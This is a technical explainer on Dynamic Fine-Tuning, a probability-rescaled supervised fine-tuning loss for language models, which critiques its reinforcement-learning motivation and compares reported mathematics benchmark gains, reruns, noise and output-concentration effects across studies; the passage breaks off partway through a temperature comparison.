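# Where probability-rescaled supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than standard fine-tuning, and where it fails

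## What is probability-rescaled fine-tuning, and what would count as better generalization?

A large language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Most then do supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses. A model that has learned to follow instructions, through SFT and often other training as well, is called an instruct model. SFT needs only demonstrations, so it is cheaper and simpler than reinforcement learning (RL), where the model produces its own answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. But SFT has a reputation for generalizing badly, meaning that the model improves on material like its training examples but stays the same or gets worse on other material.

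Probability-rescaled fine-tuning is an attempt to fix this by changing the loss, the number that training minimizes. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposed the best-known version, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token, so unlikely tokens contribute little to training. The reported gains on mathematics are several times those of standard SFT, but results on other tasks are mixed. Interpreting them requires knowing how the change affects training and which kind of generalization each experiment measured.

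### The two losses

Take a prompt and a demonstrated response. At each position the model reads the prompt and the demonstrated tokens so far (never tokens of its own), and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Write p for the probability that lands on the token the demonstration has next. Standard SFT minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), summed over the tokens of the response:

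L(SFT) = −Σ log p

A token with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, and a token with p = 0.01 adds about 4.6. The amount grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training then computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

DFT puts a weight in front of each term:

L(DFT) = −Σ sg(p) log p

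The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. The software multiplies the token's loss by p, but treats that multiplier as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Training therefore still raises the probability of every demonstrated token, though less strongly when the token is unlikely. Without the stop-gradient, the loss on a token would be −p log p, which peaks at p ≈ 0.37, and minimizing it would push the probability of every token below that point towards zero. Switching from standard fine-tuning to DFT takes one line of code. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, which covers a widely used training library, lists DFT as a setting (`loss_type="dft"`), with a form of NLL as the default.

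DFT produces the same gradient as maximizing each token's probability p directly, without the logarithm. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so DFT's gradient on each token is −p × (1/p) × ∇p, which equals −∇p. Wu and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, a general study of losses based on token probability, where they call DFT "essentially equivalent" to the −p objective. The two losses have different values during training but produce the same updates.

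The −p form is easier to interpret. The sum of p over a response is the number of tokens the model would be expected to get right if it sampled one token at each position, given the demonstrated text before it. Each missed token lowers this count by at most one, however improbable it was. Under NLL, one token at p = 0.01 adds as much to the loss as 44 tokens at p = 0.9.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

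Wu and colleagues started from the observation that RL tends to generalize better than SFT, rather than from −p, and looked for the difference in the two methods' gradients.

1. In policy-gradient RL, the model samples a response, receives a reward, and moves its parameters to make the response more likely in proportion to the reward.
2. In SFT nothing is sampled. The gradient is −∇ log π(y\*), where y\* is the demonstrated response and π(y\*) the probability the model gives it.
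3. One can still write the SFT gradient as an average over samples from the model. Sum over all possible responses, keep only the one that matches y\*, then multiply and divide each term by its probability π(y).
4. The result looks like a policy gradient in which an exact match with the demonstration earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and a factor 1/π(y) multiplies the reward.
5. The factor is huge when the model finds the demonstration unlikely. Multiplying the loss by π(y\*) cancels it and leaves a reward of 1 for every demonstration.

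Wu and colleagues conclude from the fourth step that gradients become "excessively large" on unlikely demonstrations, which makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. Later papers make the same diagnosis. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes unbounded variance to the same factor, and *GFT* (2026) calls it an "explosive term" for tokens in which the model has low confidence.

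The algebra is correct. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) separately derives the same 1/p factor for single tokens. But this does not imply that SFT's updates grow like 1/p, because in the rewritten form the factor multiplies an event that happens with probability p. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, one sample in a hundred matches it on average, and that sample has a weight of 100. The average weight is therefore 1, as it was before the rewriting. Training by sampling tokens and waiting for a match would produce very noisy updates, and the noise would grow without limit as p fell. SFT takes the token directly from the dataset, so it avoids this source of noise.

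The derivative of −log p with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is p − 1, so its size is 1 − p. DFT multiplies this size by p.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Gradient size under NLL, 1 − p | Gradient size under DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The values in the NLL column can never exceed 1. If the unlikely token were a hundred times less likely, at p = 0.0001, its gradient would rise only from 0.99 to 0.9999. The gradients on all the other logits also add up to 1 − p, so they are bounded too. Wu and colleagues are right that NLL scales ∇p by 1/p where DFT scales it by 1, but the gradient of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), so the 1/p cancels the p and leaves 1 − p. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, also use the 1/p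 rewriting but add that the logit gradient stays bounded. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make the same correction in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*.

Training changes parameters, and backpropagation can magnify a bounded logit gradient. *ProFit* (2026) offers a proof that the size of a token's parameter gradient is at least a constant times 1 − p. Unlikely tokens therefore produce larger gradients than likely ones. But 1 − p never exceeds 1, so the bound does not grow like 1/p as p approaches 0.

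### What the rescaling changes

The remaining difference is which tokens dominate. Under NLL, a token at p = 0.01 pulls about ten times as hard as one at p = 0.9. Under DFT, it pulls about a ninth as hard, and tokens near p = 0.5, where the model is undecided, pull hardest.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens: 80 with probability 0.9, 15 with 0.5 and 5 with 0.01. As a rough estimate, which adds up the sizes of the tokens' gradients and ignores their different directions, the five unlikely tokens contribute 24% of the total under NLL and less than 0.5% under DFT. The total also falls by nearly half under DFT. AdamW, the optimizer Wu and colleagues use, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it would mostly cancel a uniform shrinkage but not the change in proportions.

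Whether that shift helps depends on what the unlikely tokens are. Li, He and colleagues distinguish two cases. The model may be uncertain, and the demonstration may contain something worth learning. Or the model may favor a good alternative, such as another wording or another order of steps, and the demonstration may be noise relative to what it has already learned. NLL gives unlikely tokens a large gradient in both cases, while DFT gives them a very small one. A token that starts at p = 0.0001 gets a DFT gradient of about 0.0001, so it will mostly stay improbable unless updates on other tokens raise its probability. This explanation is cruder than the one about a defective reward, but it predicts that DFT should do well where the model's own probabilities are a good guide to which tokens matter, and badly where they are not.

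The method differs from the argument in a second way. The argument concerns whole responses, so it calls for weighting each response by its probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. For 200 tokens at p = 0.8 each, that product is around 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which leaves almost no learning signal. When Wu and colleagues used this weight to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, the model averaged 15.75% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.92% before fine-tuning and 31.58% after DFT with token-level weights. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%. They adopted token-level weights for numerical stability, following common RL practice, and these weights produce the gains.

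A more formal defence of the method has the same gap. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes a proof that DFT optimizes a tighter lower bound on the RL objective than SFT does, but the proof covers the version that weights whole responses, which did not improve the model.

Tang and colleagues redo the derivation token by token, and the 1/p still cancels. But in DFT, as in SFT, the model always continues from a prefix of the demonstration, whereas in RL it continues from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. Li, He and colleagues point out that rewriting the gradient doesn't change this. The RL argument is probably best read as an account of how Wu and colleagues found the loss. It gives little independent reason to expect RL-like generalization, so the case for DFT has to rest on experiments.

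### Three meanings of generalization

In the narrowest sense, generalization means success on new problems in the training domain. Wu and colleagues train on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of competition problems with written-out solutions, and test on new mathematics problems, some much harder, from Math500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Most DFT experiments measure generalization in this sense.

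A more demanding meaning of better generalization is transfer to other domains. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using the standard loss, and tested it on programming and science. After one pass through the data, scores outside mathematics rose slightly or fell. After eight passes, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%.

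The remaining meaning is retention, or how much of its earlier ability a model keeps on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), standard SFT lowered scores on general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Retention and transfer are easy to confuse because the same benchmark can measure both. For example, a base model that improves on a programming test after training on mathematics shows transfer, while an instruct model that follows instructions less well after the same training shows forgetting.

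Much of this work draws on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which keeps the task and changes its rules or appearance, a kind of test that doesn't exactly fit any of these meanings. In one test, a model trained to navigate street routes in New York had to navigate routes in other cities. SFT lowered its success rate there from 16.7% to 11.1%, while RL raised it to 77.8%. Wu and colleagues cite this result as motivation, but a gain on new competition problems does not show that DFT closes the gap between SFT and RL on tests like this one.

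How well a model generalizes after training with the NLL loss also depends on the training data. Ren and colleagues call the question of whether SFT generalizes "under-specified". In their comparison, which used the same model and the standard loss throughout, training on long, verified solutions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 77.8% to 95.1%, while training on solutions from NuminaMath lowered it to 74.8% and cut the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) shows that, in a simplified theoretical model, SFT succeeds on unfamiliar prompts as long as the training data give enough weight to the solution methods those prompts need (a probability of at least 1/log K, where K is the total number of methods). The result of comparing DFT with SFT on one dataset therefore depends partly on that dataset.

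### How the experiments keep score

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so accuracy measured from one answer per problem is noisy. Average@16 is the mean accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem. It gives a less noisy estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Wu and colleagues report average@16 at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens.

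Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Two models with the same average@16 can have very different pass@16. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, while a model that solves every problem half the time has an average@16 of 50% but a pass@16 above 99.99%. Average@16 can therefore rise because a model has become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, while pass@k stays flat or falls.

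*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports these measures side by side for models trained on mathematics, with k between 4 and 16 depending on the benchmark. "Avg@k" is average@16 with k in place of 16. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the scores, in percent, were:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Standard SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, avg@k | 36.53 | 37.81 | 35.84 |
| Mathematics, pass@k | 59.68 | 62.47 | 53.66 |
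| Other domains, avg@k | 54.08 | 52.66 | 53.66 |

DFT scores lower than standard SFT on mathematics, by two points on single answers and almost nine on pass@k. On the other domains (science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and safety), it scores one point higher because the model lost less of its existing ability. The one-point and two-point gaps are small enough that repeating the training might change them. The pass@k gap is harder to attribute to chance, and most of it would not have shown up in average@16 alone.

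## How large are the gains on mathematical reasoning?

DFT's large gain over standard SFT on mathematics is reproducible, but its size depends heavily on the training setup. Using their own training recipe, Wu and colleagues found a gain of about 13.5 points for both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math they tested. Two other groups that copied the recipe found gains of roughly 7 to 16 points, while groups that changed it found gains of roughly 1 to 9.

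### The main experiment

Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 256 examples per update and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example. The SFT and DFT runs differed only in the loss. The scores below are average@16 in percent, and "before" means the base model without fine-tuning.

| Benchmark (problems) | 1.5B before | 1.5B SFT | 1.5B DFT | 7B before | 7B SFT | 7B DFT |
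|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (500) | 31.66 | 43.76 | 64.89 | 40.12 | 53.96 | 68.20 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 | 14.39 | 16.66 | 30.16 |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 15.88 | 12.63 | 27.08 | 17.12 | 18.93 | 33.83 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 4.16 | 1.87 | 6.87 | 6.68 | 2.48 | 8.56 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 | 27.96 | 26.09 | 45.00 |
| Average | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

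SFT adds about two points to the average and DFT adds nearly sixteen. Wu and colleagues report a DFT gain of 5.9 times the SFT gain for the smaller model and 3.8 times for the larger, but the scores in their table give 7.5 and 6.7. Ratios are a poor measure here because the SFT gain is close to zero. If the smaller model's SFT score had been one point higher, the ratio would have been about 5, and if it had been one point lower, about 14.

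SFT improves the 1.5B model on Math500 and Minerva Math, the two benchmarks where the model's solutions most need tidying up, but makes it worse on the other three. DFT improves it on all five. Part of DFT's lead on the harder tests therefore comes from avoiding the harm SFT does, though most of it comes from improving on the base model. The lead also doesn't depend on the two tiny benchmarks, since weighting every problem equally, instead of every benchmark, gives gaps of 15.4 and 14.4 points. DFT also beat SFT on Llama and DeepSeekMath models, by 1.4 to 8.3 points.

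The gain arrives early in training. On the 1.5B model, DFT took only 10 to 20 updates to pass the best score SFT ever reached, and it peaked within 120 updates on most benchmarks. Twenty updates cover about 5,000 examples. Seeing 5,000 solutions once seems unlikely to teach a model enough new mathematics to raise its score by 13 points, so much of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had.

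*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some outside support for that reading. It compares Qwen2.5-Math base models with a range of fine-tuned versions, including a 1.5B model trained with DFT. The fine-tuned models' lead largely disappears after all the models go through a brief alignment step at test time that starts from a single easy problem. Most of the fine-tuned models had other kinds of training, though, so this group result is weak evidence about DFT in particular.

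### How much of this could be noise?

Wu and colleagues report a single score for each model and benchmark, with no error bars or repeated training runs. We can still bound the standard error from randomly sampling answers, which is at most √(p(1 − p)/n) when a model gets a fraction p of n answers right. For the 1.5B model after DFT, this bound is about 0.5 points on Math500, 1.2 on AIME 2024, 1.9 on AMC 2023 and 0.5 on the five-benchmark average.

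The AIME 2024 scores are worth treating with particular caution because the benchmark has only 30 problems. Average@16 is therefore computed from 480 answers, and the 1.5B scores of 1.87% and 6.87% correspond to 9 and 33 correct answers. A single problem that a model always solves adds 3.3 points to its AIME score and 0.67 points to its overall average. Wu and colleagues cite the 7B model's fall from 6.68% to 2.48% as evidence that SFT hurts performance on hard problems. That fall is a difference of 20 correct answers, which could come from as few as two problems. Sampling more answers per problem would not help, because there would still be only 30 problems.

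Training is random too, and the paper appears to report the same setting twice with different scores. In the main results, the 1.5B model averages 31.58 after DFT. In a later comparison with importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), a related method that needs a separate reference model to compute its weights, the DFT average is 30.67. The scores differ by 2.4 points on Math500 (64.89 and 62.50), 2.0 on Minerva Math and 4.4 on AMC 2023. Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The Math500 difference is about three times what resampling answers from one model would typically produce, so the two sets of scores more likely come from separate training runs or slightly different evaluations.

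Two rows are too few to estimate run-to-run variation reliably, but a rough allowance of a point or so on the average and two to four points on a single benchmark seems reasonable. A gap of 13.5 points is far outside that range. DFT's lead over iw-SFT is within it, at 1.3 points using 31.58 or 0.4 points using 30.67. On the 7B model, iw-SFT leads 39.60 to 37.15.

### Better data, fewer trainable parameters, and images

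Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset of solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained for three passes on a filtered version of about 45,000 problems, which leaves out solutions that failed an automatic check. SFT scored 29.16 and DFT 38.19, a gap of 9.0 points.

The SFT score is more surprising than the DFT score, because better data and more passes brought SFT within 2.5 points of what DFT achieved when trained on NuminaMath-CoT. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that the quality of the solutions largely decides how well SFT generalizes. DFT still improves on SFT with the better data, but by less. Wu and colleagues write that they changed only the number of passes in the training setup, which would mean they kept the 2,048-token limit for solutions that run to as many as 8,192 tokens. If so, the limit would have cut many solutions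 short under both losses.

Another run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters. The 1.5B model scored 16.87 with SFT and 32.90 with DFT. The DFT score is slightly above the 31.58 from full training, but the difference is too small to mean much. LoRA produced the whole gain despite training so few parameters, which again suggests that DFT draws on existing ability. The SFT baseline may be weak here because Wu and colleagues kept the learning rate from full training, whereas *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that LoRA worked better with a rate 25 times as high.

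The gains on problems with images are much smaller. For these problems, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads both images and text, on the WeThink dataset.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 33.83 | 35.66 | 37.54 |
| MathVision | 21.25 | 21.02 | 22.30 |
| WeMath | 4.10 | 23.33 | 23.71 |

DFT leads SFT on all three benchmarks, by 1.9, 1.3 and 0.4 points. On WeMath, fine-tuning with either loss adds more than 19 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from training on this kind of problem rather than from the choice of loss. With one run per method, these results are weakly encouraging at best.

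### Reruns with the same recipe

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues used the equivalent −p objective to train the same two Qwen2.5-Math models. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, trained on three amounts of data. All the studies used NuminaMath-CoT for training and the same five benchmarks for evaluation.

| Source | Model | Examples | Before | SFT | DFT or −p |
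|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 100,000 | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67,000 | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,000 | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67,000 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 |
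| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 12.61 | 19.93 | 27.66 |
| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 26.04 |

Li and colleagues' results closely match the originals, with gaps of 15.8 and 13.8 points. The two papers' average scores for the models before fine-tuning differ by about a point, which gives a sense of how much evaluation alone varies between groups.

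In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, DFT does as well with 10,000 examples as with 100,000, while SFT improves by 2.4 points, so DFT's lead over SFT shrinks from 10.6 points to 7.7. At 256 examples per update, 10,000 examples amount to only 39 updates, so DFT's early gains agree with the fast early rise that Wu and colleagues saw. These comparisons use recomputed averages because three of the paper's averages do not match the benchmark scores beside them. The corrected values are 27.37 for DFT with 10,000 examples, 26.84 for DFT with 100,000, and 19.13 for SFT with 30,000. The corrections are small and do not change the pattern.

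An experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain the gap. They kept the standard loss but ignored every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. The averages were 32.04 for the 1.5B model and 38.16 for the 7B model, about the same as with −p. So most of the benefit comes from leaving out unlikely tokens, and the smooth weighting by p is not essential. In another test on the 1.5B model, they traced most of the damage under standard SFT to the least likely 10% of tokens. They also trained general Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 32B parameters and found that the advantage of −p grew with model size.

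These reruns are only partly independent. Different people ran them, so a coding error or a lucky training run at one university would probably not recur in three separate attempts. But the designs are almost the same. Li and colleagues write that their setup "largely follows" Wu and colleagues, and they share the data source, the learning rate for these models, the training software and the sampling temperature. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the same learning rate, batch size, length limit and decoding settings. *PriFT* (2026), a later paper on a related weighting method, also trains on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples and samples 16 answers at temperature 1.0. If some feature of this shared setup makes standard SFT look unusually bad, all of these papers would have the same problem.

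### Reruns with a different recipe

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, changed most of the original setup. They trained on 10,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 32 examples per update. They evaluated with their own prompt format, a temperature of 0.7 and eight answers per problem. On the same five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.72 before training, 33.86 after SFT and 35.93 after DFT. DFT's advantage over SFT was 2.1 points, less than a sixth of the original gap.

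DFT's score is close to the 37.15 that Wu and colleagues reported, but SFT's score is 10 points higher than in their paper, and the model's score before fine-tuning is more than 12 points higher. Differences in evaluation must explain the change in the score before fine-tuning. They probably explain part of the change in the SFT score too, but Hu and colleagues also altered the training settings, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. In their other test, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 42.69 before fine-tuning, 36.41 after SFT and 42.14 after DFT. DFT beat SFT by 5.7 points but did not improve on the base model.

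Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, provide a less direct test. At each position, their method samples 256 candidate tokens from the model and weights the demonstrated token's loss by the share of candidates that match it. That share estimates p, so the version with no penalty for mismatches approximates DFT, though only loosely, because they sample from a slightly flattened distribution. They trained on 5,000 OpenR1-Math examples with a learning rate a tenth of the original and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.52 with SFT and 35.31 with the DFT-like version. Qwen3-4B averaged 36.98 with SFT and 45.58 with the DFT-like version.

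The second gap is less impressive than it looks because SFT had clearly damaged that model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 86.90 before training (with a different prompt), 74.13 after SFT, and 91.03 with the DFT-like version. Ming and colleagues also ran their full method, which does penalize mismatches, with data and training settings adapted from Wu and colleagues. It beat SFT by 2.4 points on both models. Because the method and models were different, this result does not contradict the 13.5-point gap, but it suggests that the training settings alone do not guarantee a large gap.

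The measured gain depends heavily on the SFT baseline. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), compares methods for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on NuminaMath-CoT. Averaged over the four benchmarks other than Math500, it gives 29.4 for DFT and 26.8 for SFT, a gap of 2.6 points. The DFT scores match those of Wu and colleagues to within rounding, but Wu and colleagues' own SFT model averages 16.0 on these four benchmarks, which makes the gap 13.4 points. The 2.6 figure should not replace 13.4 as the estimate, because mixing numbers from different evaluations is not a fair test of DFT. The survey does show that SFT on this model and dataset can score about 10 points higher than in the original paper, under conditions that other researchers consider normal.

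DFT fell behind SFT on mathematics in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*. That experiment started from an instruct model, so its setup is further from the original than any of these.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues' boldest result is that DFT can beat reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 questions, checked the final answers automatically, and kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. They then trained the model on these with DFT and compared it with several alternatives:

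- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on correct self-generated answers with the standard loss.
- DPO trains on 100,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.
- PPO and GRPO are online RL methods, which keep collecting new answers from the model as it improves.

| Method | Five-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| DPO | 23.20 |
| RFT | 23.97 |
| PPO | 28.66 |
| GRPO | 32.00 |
| DFT on correct self-generated answers | 35.43 |

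The cleanest comparison here is between DFT and RFT, since only the loss differs. The gap is 11.5 points, nearly as large as on NuminaMath-CoT. The model wrote all of these answers itself, so an unfamiliar style in human or third-party demonstrations cannot fully explain why the standard loss does badly.

DFT's 3.4-point lead over GRPO, from one run of each method, is harder to interpret. More than three quarters of it comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, and Minerva Math. GRPO is slightly ahead on AIME 2024. Given the variation between the two DFT rows discussed above, the lead is probably more than noise, but not by much.

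The larger concern is whether the comparison with GRPO was fair. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the rest. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Wu and colleagues used groups of four. For a question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, all four answers will be correct or all will be wrong in about 66% of groups. With groups of 16, this would happen in about 19%. Small groups therefore waste most of the hard questions, where RL has the most to add.

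Wu and colleagues also do not report how many updates or how much computation the PPO and GRPO runs used, so it is unclear whether GRPO had stopped improving. They report only one learning rate for GRPO, 10⁻⁶. Results can also depend on the choice of RL algorithm. In a medical question-answering experiment in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, GRPO averaged 32.53, while DAPO, another online RL method, averaged 42.25. DFT's 3.4-point lead over one configuration of GRPO therefore does not show that DFT beats RL in general, or even well-tuned GRPO on mathematical reasoning.

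Training time is a stronger argument for DFT. In the same medical experiment, training took about half an hour with either SFT or DFT and 51 hours with GRPO. DFT takes longer on self-generated answers because someone has to produce and check 400,000 of them first, but only once.

Many developers use supervised fine-tuning to prepare a model for RL rather than choosing between the two. *SED-SFT* (2026) tests this sequence on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After the supervised stage, DFT clearly outperformed every other method on mathematics. The RL stage did not improve the DFT models further, which the paper attributes to DFT narrowing the range of answers the model would explore.

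## Do the mathematics gains reflect better reasoning or more concentrated outputs?

DFT's lead on mathematics has two main explanations. One is that the unlikely tokens in a demonstration are mostly noise, so a model learns the mathematics better by ignoring them. The other is that rescaling concentrates the model's probability on fewer continuations. The model then makes fewer random errors when it samples an answer, so its measured accuracy rises even if it has learned nothing new. If the second explanation is right, developers could get much of the benefit by training with the standard loss and sampling at a lower temperature.

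Concentration seems to explain most of the gap at temperature 1.0, the setting in the main experiments. It doesn't explain all of it.

### Are unlikely tokens noise?

Wu and colleagues suggest the noise explanation in an appendix, where they compare DFT to an older method for imitating imperfect demonstrators. The older method gives little weight to actions to which a previously trained model assigns low probability, on the theory that actions hard to predict are often mistakes. DFT applies the same idea using the current model's probabilities.

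The best evidence for this view is the test mentioned earlier, in which Li and colleagues kept the standard loss but ignored tokens with probability below 0.2. All four models averaged better across the five benchmarks than when trained with the standard loss on all tokens.

| Model | Before | Standard loss | Standard loss, ignoring p < 0.2 | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
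| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The threshold captures at least 94% of the advantage of −p on every model, and on the largest Qwen model it does slightly better than −p. In a second experiment, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning, and trained on only part of the ranking. Training on the least likely tokens alone sharply reduced accuracy. Training on only the most likely tenth beat standard SFT on all the tokens with each of the three losses they tried.

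Li and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model. But the second experiment also fits that explanation poorly. Before fine-tuning, this model already gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of 0.80, so the most likely tenth must be tokens it predicted with near certainty. Those tokens contain very little mathematics that is new to the model. If training on them raises the score more than training on full solutions does, the model is probably becoming more consistent rather than learning new methods.

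The 0.2 threshold has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 90% and another 10%. The threshold removes the second from training whether it is a mistake or a good alternative, and the remaining examples push the first towards 100%. Since the threshold also concentrates the output, these experiments don't show whether the gains come from better reasoning or more concentrated outputs.

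### Why rescaling concentrates the output

Suppose that at some point in a solution, 60% of demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "therefore". Let q be the probability the model gives to "so", and suppose it gives the rest to "therefore". The average losses are:

- NLL: −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)
- −p: −0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = −0.4 − 0.2q

NLL is lowest at q = 0.6, where the model reproduces the 60/40 split in the data. The −p loss keeps falling until q = 1, where the model always writes "so", because minimizing −p maximizes the expected share of correct guesses. A model that matches the split would guess the next token correctly 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always writes "so" would be right 60% of the time.

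A real dataset rarely contains the same context twice, but the model generalizes across similar contexts, so they have a similar effect. Contexts with more than one plausible continuation also seem to be common. *LP-SFT* (2026) cites a finding that the entropy of language models' next-token predictions clusters near ln 1, ln 2 and ln 3. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it equals ln k when k options are equally likely, so these clusters correspond to positions where the model has one, two or three plausible continuations.

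Wu and colleagues found signs of this concentration when they plotted the probabilities trained models give the demonstrated tokens. Standard SFT raised probabilities fairly broadly, but mostly for unlikely tokens. DFT moved more tokens into the highest and lowest probability bins. DPO, GRPO and PPO did the same, but much more mildly.

The tokens in DFT's lowest-probability bin were generally punctuation and words like "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues take this to mean that models shouldn't try to fit every token equally, and may not need to fit grammatical words as closely. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't make these tokens errors, since a solution that starts with "let" is usually no worse than one that doesn't. The differences are probably mostly variation in style, and a model that ignores them settles on one style.

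DFT also has a feedback loop, because its weights come from the model it is training. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and keeps its weight large. *PriFT* tracked this in Llama-2-7B during DFT on 10,000 medical questions. On held-out examples, the tokens that the original model ranked highest quickly approached a probability of 1, and those it ranked lowest approached 0. Standard SFT had a weaker effect of the same kind.

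Concentration can raise accuracy a lot because solutions are long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful slip, a 500-token answer has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none. Cutting the chance per token to 0.01% raises this to 95%. This calculation overstates the damage because models can correct some mistakes, but small amounts of probability on bad tokens still matter when a model samples hundreds of tokens.

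### What happens at lower temperatures?

Lowering the temperature removes most of these slips without any training. At temperature T, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, a 0.1% chance of a slip at each token falls to about one in a million, so more than 99.9% of 500-token answers contain no slips. If slips explain most of DFT's lead, a lower temperature should help SFT models a lot and DFT models only a little.

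*GFT* evaluates the same two Qwen2.5-Math models, also trained on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples, but samples at temperature 0.5, while Wu and colleagues sampled at 1.0. The two papers share two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | SFT at 1.0 | DFT at 1.0 | SFT at 0.5 | DFT at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, 1.5B | 18.75 | 38.13 | 31.25 | 36.40 |
| AMC 2023, 7B | 26.09 | 45.00 | 41.88 | 51.09 |
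| Minerva Math, 1.5B | 13.04 | 20.94 | 23.99 | 23.75 |
| Minerva Math, 7B | 16.66 | 30.16 | 31.82 | 35.31 |

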